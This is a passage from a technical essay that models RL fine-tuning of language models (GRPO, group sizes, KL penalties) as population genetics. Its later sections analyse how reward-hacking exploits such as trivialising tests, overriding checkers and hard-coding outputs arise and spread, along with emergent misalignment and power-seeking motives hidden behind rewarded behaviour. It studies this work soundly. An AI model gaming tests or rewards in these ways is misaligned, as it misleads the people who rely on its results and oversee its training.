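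It is uncertain which update better describes a real network. The ordinary gradient is a plausible description when two methods diverge at a single token, because the competing tokens have separate logits at that position. But the network computes those logits from shared weights, and common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient for each weight. Repeating a training run many times from the same model with different random seeds would help show whether drift or the gradient's bias dominates. Under drift, different correct methods should win in different runs, roughly in proportion to their starting frequencies, whereas the gradient's bias should make the initial favourite win nearly every time.

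### Proofs that training collapses onto one answer

The strongest mathematical result comes from Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. They consider a policy with K equally good answers and one bad one, each with its own logit. They prove that if the step size is small enough, REINFORCE and GRPO without a KL penalty will, with probability 1, end up giving all the probability to a single good answer.

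The proof first shows that the bad answer's probability goes to zero. It then tracks the odds against the leading good answer, which are the total probability of all other answers divided by the leading answer's probability. Under softmax, the randomness of the updates reduces these odds on average, even when the average change in the logits favours no answer. The odds therefore keep shrinking as long as the updates stay random enough.

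With REINFORCE, the updates do stay random, because the version in the proof uses no baseline and reinforces every correct sample, even when all samples are correct. For GRPO, Dang and colleagues derive their lower bound on the randomness for groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers, and such groups become rare as training succeeds. The conclusion still seems to hold if one counts only these mixed groups. The policy does not change between them, and another always arrives eventually because no probability reaches exactly zero, though the waits get longer and longer.

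With one wrong type and groups of fixed size, the common type's lead eventually grows only as the square root of the number of steps, so a tenfold increase in the lead takes about a hundred times as many steps. In the earlier example, the ratio of the common to the rare correct type was 24 to 1 at a pass rate of 99%, and it reaches 230 to 1 only at 99.99%. A developer who stops training at a realistic pass rate will therefore see a clear loss of variety, but nothing like complete collapse.

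*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes collapse as self-reinforcing. The reward is the same for any mixture of correct answers, so the objective does not preserve variety. Common correct answers appear in more rollouts and get larger total updates, which makes them more common still. A correct answer whose probability is far below 1/G rarely appears in a group of G rollouts, so it gets almost no reinforcement.

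Their description resembles a Pólya urn, a classic model of self-reinforcement in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Early luck has lasting effects, but the proportions settle at some random mixture because each new ball matters less as the urn fills. GRPO with replicator updates behaves similarly, since its updates shrink as the pass rate rises. One colour takes over only if the urn's rule gives common colours more than their proportional share of new balls, as the ordinary gradient does.

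On average, batches contain common answers exactly in proportion to their probability. The systematic bias comes from the update, which turns a proportional number of samples into a more than proportional gain. Lochab and colleagues instead attribute the first part of the imbalance to sampling, saying that common answers are over-represented in batches. Their formula for the growth of the ratio has the same factor of p_a − p_b as the ordinary gradient column above.

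They tested the account with a small softmax policy with three correct outputs. The ratio between the probabilities of the dominant correct output and a minority one grew during training, and probability eventually concentrated on the initially preferred output. When all outputs started equally likely, probability concentrated on whichever correct output happened to be over-represented in the samples. The second result is clear evidence of drift, because the gradient had no initial preference to amplify. However, the policy has a separate logit for each output, so these tests can't show whether a language model behaves the same way.

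Lochab and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Gai and colleagues that proposes a method called differential smoothing. They say the paper shows that biases in selection and reinforcement amplify the original model's imbalances among correct answers, even when training includes a KL penalty.

Variety can also fall before reinforcement learning starts. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on worked solutions to school mathematics problems and sampled 100 answers to each test problem at several stages. As this supervised training went on, the samples contained fewer distinct final answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic, and their wording grew more alike. The training didn't use the model's own samples, so drift from finite groups can't have been the cause. A model that shows little variety after reinforcement learning may have lost much of its variety before that stage.

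They found that averaging the weights of a late checkpoint with those of an early one was a simple partial remedy. On MATH500, the averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the late checkpoint when they sampled several answers and chose among them. Reinforcement learning that started from averaged models also reached higher accuracy with less data. These results fit the idea that selection needs variety to act on, although averaging also changes the model in other ways.

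### How a KL penalty opposes drift

In the replicator model, a KL penalty for departing from a frozen reference model makes a type fitter as it becomes rarer. With a penalty of strength β, a type that has fallen to a hundredth of its reference frequency gets a fitness bonus of 4.6β.

Suppose that two correct types have equal rewards and equal reference frequencies. The penalty shrinks the logarithm of their ratio by a fraction ηβ at each step, while drift keeps disturbing it. For small disturbances with N_e = G/η², the two effects balance when the logarithm has a standard deviation of

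√(2η/(Gβ))

With G = 16, η = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this is 0.35, so the ratio usually stays within about 1.4 to 1. With β = 0.001, the formula gives 3.5, or a ratio of more than 30 to 1. The approximation is inaccurate that far from equality, but a penalty this weak clearly does little to stop drift. A larger group also helps, because it reduces the disturbance without weakening the pull.

Dang and colleagues prove a related result for REINFORCE with a KL penalty. If training converges, the correct answers end up in the same proportions as in the initial model. Once training stops changing the policy, every correct answer must have the same total fitness, and since their rewards are equal, their penalties must be equal too. The theorem doesn't cover GRPO or give a convergence time. With an ordinary gradient step, the update to a type's logit is scaled by the type's frequency, so a very rare type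 recovers slowly.

This may reconcile the theorem with the result that Lochab and colleagues attribute to Gai and colleagues. The proportions could become more unequal during training even if they would eventually return to their starting values. The theorem also implies that the penalty can't make a model more varied than its reference. If supervised fine-tuning has already removed most of the variety, the penalty preserves what is left.

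An entropy bonus pushes all answers towards equal frequencies. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model, it makes the logarithm of the ratio between two correct answers' frequencies shrink exponentially, but it also keeps wrong answers in the population. At equilibrium, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and an entropy weight of ε, each wrong answer is e^(−1/ε) times as frequent as each correct one. When ε is 0.1, that is about 1 in 22,000. But a prompt may have a million wrong answers for every correct one, and the wrong answers together would then be about 45 times as frequent as the correct ones.

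Two papers therefore propose protecting variety only among correct answers. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar would penalise the policy for concentrating on correct answers that resemble each other. Lochab and colleagues shift some of GRPO's advantage from common correct answers to rare ones, so fitness falls as frequency rises. Their method improved pass@k and variety across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, while pass@1 remained competitive. The largest gain in pass@64 on AIME 2024 was 10 percentage points, or three problems out of 30. They trained without a KL penalty, so their results don't show how much the method would add to training that already uses one.

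## Experiments that vary the number of rollouts

In most experiments, very small groups of rollouts make training noisier, and adding rollouts eventually stops helping. Some experiments show little gain beyond eight rollouts per prompt, but in another, a stalled model started improving again with 512. The results are hard to compare because changing the group size always changes something else too.

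### What else changes with the group size

Suppose an update uses 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts in all. A researcher who wants 32 rollouts per prompt has several options.

| Held fixed | Prompts per update | Rollouts per update | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per update, number of updates | 64 | 2,048 | Training uses four times as many rollouts |
| Rollouts per update, number of updates | 16 | 512 | The model sees each prompt a quarter as often |
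| Prompts per update, total rollouts | 64 | 2,048 | The model gets a quarter as many updates |

Zero-variance groups also become rarer as groups get larger. At a pass rate of 10%, 34% of groups of 4 contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 57% of groups of 8 and 97% of groups of 32.

Adding rollouts also makes the baseline more accurate, but most of that improvement comes from the first few. Suppose a prompt has a 50% pass rate and each rollout is compared with the average of the others. In a group of two, a correct rollout gets a weight of 1 if its partner is wrong and 0 if its partner is right. Its mean squared weight is 0.5, whereas a constant weight with the same average would give 0.25, so the noisy baseline doubles this source of noise. At this pass rate, the general factor is 1 + 1/(G − 1) for a group of G rollouts. It is 1.14 for groups of 8 and 1.07 for groups of 16, so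 improving the baseline beyond eight rollouts reduces this noise only slightly.

In GRPO, group size changes what training maximises. The earlier slope formula gives groups of two a slope of exactly 1 at every pass rate, so they maximise the plain pass rate. Groups of 16 have a slope of 3.7 at a pass rate of 1% and 1.9 at 50%, which gives hard prompts more relative weight.

### More rollouts for the same prompts

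In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts. For a given number of unique prompts, groups of 32 had the lowest error. But they also used eight times as many rollouts as groups of 4, so this comparison favours large groups.

When the researchers instead compared runs that used the same amount of computation, small groups did better when that amount was low and large groups did better when it was high. The population account predicts this, because early differences in reward are large enough to outweigh drift even in a small population, but later ones are not. An explanation based on ordinary gradient variance predicts it equally well, because noise of the same size does more harm as the average gradient shrinks.

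Another experiment by Tan and colleagues makes the result per unique prompt less useful in practice. They fixed the total amount of training data and repeated a smaller set of prompts to fill it. Up to 25 repetitions did not significantly hurt performance, but 100 led to overfitting. A developer could therefore give each prompt 4 rollouts on each of 8 passes instead of 32 on a single pass, and the model could improve between passes.

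Reusing prompts can fail when the prompt set is very small. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts, each used about 80 times, but did learn from 1,000. The paper suggests that many of the 30 prompts soon produced only zero-variance groups. This is plausible, but the paper does not report how many groups had zero variance.

In several smaller ablations, scores stop improving at small group sizes. *S²-RL* (2026) uses GRPO to build compact training sets for image segmentation. Its score was 14.96 with groups of 4, 15.43 with groups of 8 and 15.52 with groups of 16, and the last gain is smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.2. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains a model to locate items on a screen, reached its highest accuracy with groups of 6, and its accuracy was substantially lower with groups of 8. Neither drift nor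 gradient noise explains why two extra rollouts would reduce accuracy, so the drop probably reflects variation between runs or an interaction with other settings.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* compared groups of 2, 4 and 8 rollouts on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the training objective fluctuated less as groups grew. It suggests a stronger KL penalty to offset the noise of small groups. The earlier formula for drift under a KL penalty gives the same trade-off, because the predicted drift depends on group size and penalty strength only through their product. Halving the group size and doubling the penalty therefore leaves the predicted drift unchanged, although a strong penalty also restricts learning.

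Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Meta found a much larger effect when they trained models to judge whether content breaks a policy (*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*).

| Rollouts per prompt | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Task 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The measure in the paper's table is unlabeled, but it is probably recall at 90% precision, the share of violations the model catches when 90% of its flags are correct. The score for Task 2 levels off at 32 rollouts. The score for Task 1 nearly quadruples by 64 rollouts and then drops, though the drop may be noise, since other scores for this task have confidence intervals of about ±0.1.

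The rise on Task 1 may come mostly from more samples per update rather than more rollouts per prompt. In a separate test on this task, raising the number of samples per update from 128 to 1,024 increased recall from 0.18 to 0.81. The paper doesn't say whether the number of prompts per update stayed the same when the number of rollouts per prompt increased. If it did, each update also used more samples, which could account for the whole gain.

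### Groups of two

In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with either 16 rollouts per prompt or 2, the smallest group that allows a comparison. Training with 2 used 150,000 rollouts instead of 1.2 million and took 21% of the time. The paper reports that it kept 98.1% of the performance of training with 16.

The averages below cover five pairs of training runs and five mathematics benchmarks. Here pass@1 is the average accuracy of 32 sampled answers.

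| | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 (%) | 22.4 | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| Pass@32 (%) | 51.6 | 57.7 | 57.8 |

The 98.1% figure slightly overstates how well the small groups did, because the models could already solve some problems before training. Groups of two achieved about 94% of the larger groups' gain in pass@1. Their pass@1 was lower in 19 of 25 comparisons, so the deficit is small but fairly consistent. Their pass@32 was lower in only 11 of 25, and the two group sizes are level on average.

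Wu and colleagues argue that a group of rollouts helps mainly by providing a contrast between right and wrong answers. With pass-or-fail rewards, the GRPO gradient for a group is proportional to the average gradient of the correct rollouts minus that of the wrong ones. Answers to the same prompt have much in common, such as format and opening steps, so the subtraction cancels noise that both sides share. If the two gradients have correlation ρ, subtracting the best multiple of one from the other leaves 1 − ρ² of the variance, so a correlation of 0.7 would remove about half. A breeder who compares littermates similarly removes variation that they share, and two littermates are enough for a comparison.

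Wu and colleagues prove that splitting rollouts across several visits to a prompt does not reduce the chance of finding a correct answer, even for hard prompts, which seem to need larger groups. Eight visits with two rollouts each do at least as well as one visit with 16 if the pass rate never drops below its starting level. However, the main experiment did not give small groups those extra visits. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of two contains a correct answer 2% of the time, compared with 15% for a group of 16.

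Pairs also waste more rollouts as the model improves. At a pass rate of 90%, 82% of pairs have zero variance. In a longer run, the researchers replaced these pairs with new ones, as *DAPO* does. Groups of two then scored higher than groups of 16 in less time.

The nearly equal pass@32 is weaker evidence against drift than the simplest formula, N_e = G/η², implies. That formula gives groups of two an effective population size one-eighth that of the larger groups, but the difference is smaller with GRPO's actual weights. For competition among correct answers, the effective size for pairs is one-quarter as large on a prompt with a 50% pass rate. At a 10% pass rate it is about the same for both, because most pairs produce no update. These figures are for a single step of a given size, and pairs also learn less per step, so the drift account predicts somewhat more drift for the same progress,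 but not a collapse.

### A fixed number of rollouts per update

In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to control simulated robot arms. They kept each update at 512 rollouts and compared groups of 8, 16 and 32. To a pass-or-fail reward, they added a small score for movement quality, which reflects factors such as how hard the robot hit other objects. Every success still outranks every failure, but rewards now usually vary even within groups where all attempts succeed or all fail, so selection can act on those groups too.

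The added score helped most with groups of 8, less with groups of 16 and hardly at all with groups of 32. The rate of zero-variance groups predicts this decline. At a success rate of 10%, ordinary training needs 1.76 times as many rollouts to get a usable group of 8 as it would if every group were usable. The factor is 1.23 for groups of 16 and 1.04 for groups of 32. On much harder tasks the benefit should persist at larger group sizes, since at a success rate of 1% the factor is still 3.6 for groups of 32.

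Recovering wasted groups may not fully explain the benefit. In another test, adding the quality score to every group gave nearly twice the success rate of adding it only to groups whose outcomes were all the same. This suggests that the score also helps in groups with mixed outcomes. If so, some benefit should have remained at 32 rollouts, where most groups are mixed.

*Learning Without Critics?* (2025), which applied GRPO to classical reinforcement-learning environments, also found that small groups did well. Groups of 8 generally beat groups of up to 128. Larger groups meant fewer updates for the same amount of experience. The groups were also formed from environments running in parallel, where differences in return may depend more on the situations each one encountered than on how well the policy acted. Because answers to one prompt all start from the same situation, the result is weak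 evidence about the best group size for them.

Accumulated drift depends on the total number of rollouts per prompt, so the population account predicts that group size will have little effect of its own when that total is fixed. Group size still affects how many groups have zero variance and how noisy the baseline is, and both effects are largest in small groups.

### Hundreds of rollouts per prompt

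In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of the *ProRL* method and continued its training with 512 rollouts per prompt. Its mathematics performance started rising again, whereas it stayed flat and later declined when training continued with the original 16 rollouts.

Generating many answers to one prompt at once also nearly doubled the number of samples the GPUs produced in a given time, and fewer groups had zero variance. NVIDIA promotes the method as more efficient than adding training steps. The evidence comes from a model that had already plateaued, and the lay summary of *BroRL* recommends the method especially for such models.

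A stalled model might need larger groups because, after thousands of steps, many of its remaining failures are on prompts it almost never solves. At a pass rate of 0.5%, a group of 16 contains a correct answer about 8% of the time, compared with 92% for a group of 512. The method also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group, so a larger group doesn't change the relative weight of hard prompts as it would under GRPO.

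Liu and colleagues give a further explanation based on the answers that a group misses. They model a single choice among tokens, each with its own logit. Rewarding the correct tokens in the sample and penalising the wrong ones always raises the total probability of correct tokens. The update also changes the logits of unsampled tokens, lowering them if the probability-weighted sum of the sampled tokens' rewards is positive and raising them if it is negative. A sample with mostly positive rewards can therefore lower the probability of correct tokens that it missed.

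The expected size of this effect for a token with probability p is proportional to p²(1 − p)^N, where N is the number of rollouts. For a token with a probability of 1%, the factor (1 − p)^N falls from 0.85 with 16 rollouts to 0.006 with 512, so large groups leave out few tokens with a significant probability.

They tested this in a simulation with 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct. Over 1,000 steps, some correct tokens became less probable with small groups, while all of them became more probable with very large groups. This resembles the loss of types from a small population, but the larger groups also drew far more samples in total. Groups of 4 drew 4,000 samples, fewer than the number of correct tokens, while the largest groups, of 51,200, drew 51 million. The simulation therefore can't separate the benefit of large groups from the benefit of more samples.

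The paper also argues that larger groups improve pass@k because they make the total probability of correct answers more likely to rise. This conclusion follows for a single prompt but not for a benchmark average, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

### Giving some prompts more rollouts than others

Using the same group size for every prompt is wasteful if prompts differ in difficulty. A prompt with a 50% pass rate needs 5 rollouts to have at least a 90% chance of producing both right and wrong answers, while a prompt with a 10% pass rate needs 22 and one with a 1% pass rate needs 230. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* derives closed-form formulas for choosing the number of samples.

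*XRPO* replaces a uniform allocation, such as 16 rollouts for every prompt, with one that adapts during training to explore difficult prompts better. Wu and colleagues cite three 2025 papers that instead reduce the total number of rollouts through selective or adaptive sampling. Finding rare correct answers can conflict with reducing noise in the overall gradient, because the first requires many rollouts on hard prompts, while the second favours prompts of medium difficulty, where rewards vary most. The best allocation therefore depends on how much a first success on a hard prompt is worth.

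Developers can also drop prompts before training. Liu and colleagues at Meta had an 8-billion-parameter model answer each of 677 moderation examples six times, sorted the examples by whether the answers agreed, and trained the model on different subsets with GRPO. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall, and PRAUC summarises precision across all levels of recall.

| Training examples | Number | F1 | PRAUC |
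|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Answers disagreed, or all were correct | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| All answers correct | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Answers disagreed | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Training on the 61 examples with disagreement worked at least as well as training on all 677. We would expect this if selection needs variation, and it may help explain why 61 prompts were enough here when 30 prompts failed in the safety experiment. According to the paper, removing the hardest examples consistently helps, but the second row is slightly worse than the first. The subset sizes are also slightly inconsistent, since 566 and 61 add up to 627, not 601.

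### What pass@k says about variety

On a single problem, pass@k depends only on the model's pass rate, not on how many different correct methods it uses, although researchers often use pass@k to measure how much variety a model retains. Averaged over a benchmark, it mainly measures how many problems the model can still solve at least occasionally.

It is even less informative for yes-or-no questions, where repeated guessing is enough to produce a correct answer. On such a task, Liu and colleagues at Meta also measured how often at least half of a model's answers were correct. Before reinforcement learning, this share rose from 0.72 with one answer to 0.77 with 32, compared with a rise from 0.82 to 0.83 afterwards. Training had made the model more accurate and its repeated answers to the same question more alike.

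Some changes to how GRPO weights answers can affect pass@k even when the number of rollouts stays the same, but others don't. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), GRPO, Dr. GRPO and a third variant scored between 76.5% and 77.8% at pass@1 on one test, and all three scored 95.0% at pass@256. Removing the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, therefore made no visible difference to pass@256.

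*F-GRPO* (2026) reweights the update to keep the model from forgetting rare answers. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the average over nine benchmarks from 30.6% to 32.1% at pass@1 and from 51.9% to 56.9% at pass@32. We would expect the larger gain at pass@32 if F-GRPO preserves rare correct answers, but also if it simply improved results on the hardest problems. Directly counting the different correct solution methods would be better evidence.

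### Separating drift from other gradient noise

The population account and the ordinary gradient-variance account both predict most of these results, including diminishing returns from larger groups, a best group size that grows with the budget, and no learning from groups without variation. They agree because drift is the part of the gradient noise that changes the proportions of answer types. The rest of the noise comes from differences within a type, such as wording.

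The evidence is also limited mostly to open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model would solve more of the same prompts, which would change the number of zero-variance groups and probably the best group size. Few of the experiments repeated each setting often enough to measure variation between runs, where drift should be easiest to see.

Suppose a prompt has a 10% pass rate and two correct methods that start out equally common, and training runs with a step size of 0.05 until nearly every answer passes. The replicator model predicts that one method's final share of the correct answers will have a standard deviation across runs of about 15 percentage points for groups of 8 rollouts and about 6 points for groups of 64. Twenty runs at each group size should be enough to detect the difference.

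A researcher could separate drift from the rest of the noise by changing how the program selects rollouts for training. For each prompt, the program would sample 512 rollouts and train on 16 of them. In one set of runs it would choose the 16 at random, and in the other it would choose them so that each answer type appears in nearly the same proportion as in the full 512. Both sets would train on the same number of rollouts and keep most of the noise from wording, but the second would have much less drift. If models in the second set retained more correct methods, drift would be the likely cause of the extra loss in the first. If both sets lost variety equally fast, the more likely cause would be the ordinary gradient's bias towards common answers.

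## Rare behaviours: being sampled, being reinforced and crossing a loss of reward

Before training, a model may show some behaviour, such as an exploit, only once in thousands of answers. An exploit uses a flaw in the scoring to pass without doing the task. For an exploit to become common, training has to sample it, that answer has to earn a reward above its group's average, and the exploit then has to outgrow competing behaviours. Group size and normalisation affect these steps differently.

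### Waiting for the first appearance

If each rollout shows a behaviour with probability q, at least one of N rollouts shows it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. The table assumes a constant q and 1,024 rollouts per step, as in the earlier example of 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each.

| Training steps | Rollouts | q = 1 in 10,000 | q = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 9.7% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10,240 | 64% | 1.0% |
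| 100 | 102,400 | 99.996% | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,024,000 | almost 100% | 64% |

The average wait is 1/q rollouts, which is about 10 steps for the more common behaviour and nearly 1,000 for the rarer one. Group size matters here only because it changes the total number of rollouts. Normalisation has no direct effect, because the program computes advantages after sampling.

Sampling settings can greatly affect how often a rare behaviour appears. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of exploits in programming tasks, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes improbable tokens rarer. If a token has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a single strong rival, this temperature reduces it to about 1 in 19,000. The study also sampled only from the most probable tokens that together cover 95% of the probability, which would exclude that token altogether. With these settings, a rare behaviour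 can appear only through choices where the model is less certain.

### What the first success earns

Suppose one of 16 rollouts uses an exploit that always passes. Under GRPO, its advantage is 3.87 if the other 15 rollouts fail, 1.00 if seven of them pass and 0.26 if fourteen pass. If all 15 pass, the exploit gets no reinforcement. Reinforcement is therefore strongest on prompts that the model can't otherwise solve.

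Without division by the standard deviation, the same advantages are 0.94, 0.50, 0.06 and zero. Dividing therefore roughly doubles the weight of an exploit on a prompt where no other answer is rewarded, relative to an exploit on a prompt where half the answers are rewarded.

A bigger group raises the advantage of a lone success but usually spreads the update over more rollouts. On a hopeless prompt, the average push towards the exploit is about q√(G − 1) per visit, in line with GRPO's limit for rare successes. Increasing the group from 16 to 64 rollouts roughly doubles this push but takes four times as many samples. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the average push is q(1 − 1/G), which hardly depends on group size.

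### Competition from honest answers

In a biological population, most new mutants disappear even when they are useful. Kimura's formula gives a single mutant with a 5% advantage in a large population about a 10% chance of taking over. A rare behaviour in a policy is less easily lost, because it stays in the policy even when it doesn't appear in a sample.

Competition from honest solutions is the bigger obstacle. Suppose the exploit has a probability of 1 in 10,000 on a prompt that the model solves honestly 10% of the time. Both kinds of answer earn the same reward, so under the replicator equation honest solutions stay 1,000 times as common and the exploit levels off at about 0.1% of answers. The ordinary gradient would leave it with an even smaller share. But if the honest pass rate is 1 in a million, the exploit starts out 100 times as common as honest solutions and comes to dominate. We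 should therefore expect exploits to become common first on prompts the model can't solve honestly, then spread to other prompts through the shared weights.

### Following a planted exploit

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments that measured how long a rare behaviour takes to spread. The company had Llama-3.2-1B write stories about an ancient forest and added a hidden bonus to the reward when a story used a particular word. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

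| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Under the replicator equation, the odds of a favoured word grow by a constant factor per step. The first two rows fit this well, with growth of about 25% per step, but at that rate "Tuesday" would have needed only 28 steps. The simplest ordinary-gradient model predicts too many steps for "Tuesday": with its step size set to give 18 steps for "Midnight", it predicts about 4 for "Forgotten" and 165 for "Tuesday". The results fall between the two models' predictions, so the odds of a favoured word seem to grow more slowly in a real network when the word is rare, but the slowdown is smaller than the simplest model implies.

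The data don't support a firmer conclusion. All the starting shares are multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests that the three rarest words appeared one, two and three times in a sample of 640 stories. The words also differ in how well they suit a forest setting. Training on "Tuesday" changed the frequencies of many other words, as if the model had to write a different kind of story to include it.

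Prime Intellect concludes that no behaviour is too rare for training to amplify. That may be true with unlimited sampling, but the experiment did not test very rare behaviours. If the batch size counts rollouts, a run had 12,800 rollouts, and a word that occurs in 1 in a million rollouts would have had a 1.3% chance of appearing at all.

In other runs, the company kept a hidden bonus for the word "silver" and varied the visible task of following style rules. The word reached half of the answers after 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule, which it almost never did. It took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, which the model always satisfied, and 77 steps when the score was an average over seven rules and the model could gradually improve. A rule against the letter "v" sped up the spread of "silver" even though the word breaks that rule, apparently because the visible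 task became harder to improve on.

Prime Intellect explains this as competition for a limited learning signal. If the training program divides by the group's standard deviation, a more exact explanation is that the visible task slows the exploit by making the divisor larger. For example, if half the answers earn a bonus of 0.2 and nothing else varies, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the bonus is worth two standard deviations. If the visible score adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.2, the combined standard deviation is about 0.22, and the same bonus is worth only 0.9 standard deviations.

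### Exploits in programming tasks

For *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues followed exploits step by step over 325 GRPO runs with two small Qwen models. In most runs, the model could write its own test function and pass by making the tests trivial. The team defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts used an exploit.

A policy that used exploits more often before training could still take longer to reach the halfway mark, so a model's starting rate did not determine its onset. Onset could come earlier with groups of up to 64 rollouts than with groups of 16. Each step used 16 prompts regardless of group size, so the largest groups used four times as many rollouts per step. Because the researchers measured onset in steps, the result doesn't show that larger groups produce exploits after fewer rollouts. The earlier onset could come from finding the exploit sooner, from the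 higher advantage of a lone success, or from less noise.

Chance made a large difference to when onset occurred. When the researchers used five runs to predict the median onset of five more runs with the same settings, the average error was 24%. The average rises to 27% without one recipe whose error was exactly zero, probably because most of its runs never reached onset.

Their simulator predicted onset better than the five real runs did, with an error of 11%, or 13% without that recipe. The simulator stores the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else for each prompt. At each step, it draws a random group of outcomes, converts them into group-relative advantages and changes the probabilities for every prompt. The researchers fitted the effects of one prompt on another to ten real runs of the smaller model, then used the simulator to predict runs of the larger one.

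This closely resembles a population-genetic simulation, with random sampling, selection and transmission between prompts. Its success supports the idea that the frequencies of a few behaviours are enough to predict when exploits take over. That success doesn't confirm either of the equations used so far, because the simulator learned its rules of change from data.

The order of the prompts also affected when onset occurred. Putting easy prompts first led to earlier onset than many other orders did, possibly because the hard prompts were then grouped late in training, with few correct answers to compete with the exploit. The four orders that the researchers designed and chose with the simulator delayed onset by an average of 97% compared with four simpler ones.

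In a second set of tasks, the model could pass by satisfying only the examples printed in the prompt. At first, faulty programs that happened to satisfy the examples were much more common than programs that hard-coded the expected outputs. Hard-coding still came to dominate. A likely reason is that it works on any problem with printed examples, whereas each faulty program works only on its own problem.

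Exploits can also spread to tasks outside training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles that the model could pass by overriding the checker. The model's rate of exploits on a separate programming test, where the exploit was different, rose from 3% before reinforcement learning to 17% afterwards.

How soon a model starts exploiting a flaw in the reward also depends on the kind of flaw. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted six different biases in a scoring model and found that the onset of exploitation varied widely between them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that Qwen models learned exploits very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked for them.

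### Anthropic's study and its replication

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) studied exploits in the company's own training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe its method and results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic either told the model about the exploits in its prompt or first trained it on invented documents that described them. It then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks where those exploits worked. Models that learned the exploits also behaved badly in unrelated tests, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

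Both methods give the model knowledge of the exploits before selection starts. The study therefore provides evidence about what happens once a model can use the exploits, but little about how long an uninformed model would take to discover them.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment in 2026 with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them at most strengths of the KL penalty. When information about the exploits came only from about 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models learned the exploits and neither GPT-OSS model did, in two runs each.

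Before reinforcement learning, the models that had read the documents very rarely used the exploits without a hint, and the original models never used them in the tests. To get the behaviour started, the researchers used larger groups and a looser upper clipping limit than in the runs with descriptions in the prompt. Harder problems also made exploits more consistent. These choices fit the account, since they increase sampling, allow larger gains for rare tokens and weaken competition, but the researchers made them to get the experiment working and did not report testing each one separately. Misbehaviour in unrelated tests was much less consistent than the exploits.

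### Selection acts on behaviour, not on motives

A reward depends on what the model writes, not on why it writes it. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris start from this point in their behavioural selection model of December 2025. They describe a model's behaviour as the product of cognitive patterns, such as goals and habits. A pattern gains influence over the finished model to the extent that training reinforces the behaviour it causes.

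Several motives can lead a model to the same highly rewarded behaviour. The model might aim for reward itself, or for something that tends to come with reward, such as passing tests or pleasing users. It might also aim for power after training and treat high reward as a way to get it. If all these motives lead to the same answers on every training prompt, reward can't distinguish between them.

Motives that lead to equal reward are like neutral variants in population genetics, as are equally rewarded answer types. Which motive prevails depends heavily on what the model was like before reinforcement learning.

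However, even a small difference in behaviour could matter. Suppose two motives start out equally common, and one has a higher average advantage by 0.001. With 16 rollouts and a step size of 0.1, the formula for fixation gives that motive a 54% chance of replacing the other. But a motive may affect answers to all 64 prompts in the batch, and counting all 1,024 rollouts raises the chance above 99.9%. This calculation makes the strong assumption that a motive is a single adjustable type.

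An experiment by EleutherAI, a research group, shows how one behaviour can have different causes. The group fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on worked examples of exploits, then tested it on other kinds of exploit. Its exploit rate rose from about 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 61% at a late one. Early on, most exploits followed ordinary reasoning with no sign of intent to cheat. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of successful exploits had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% at a later one.

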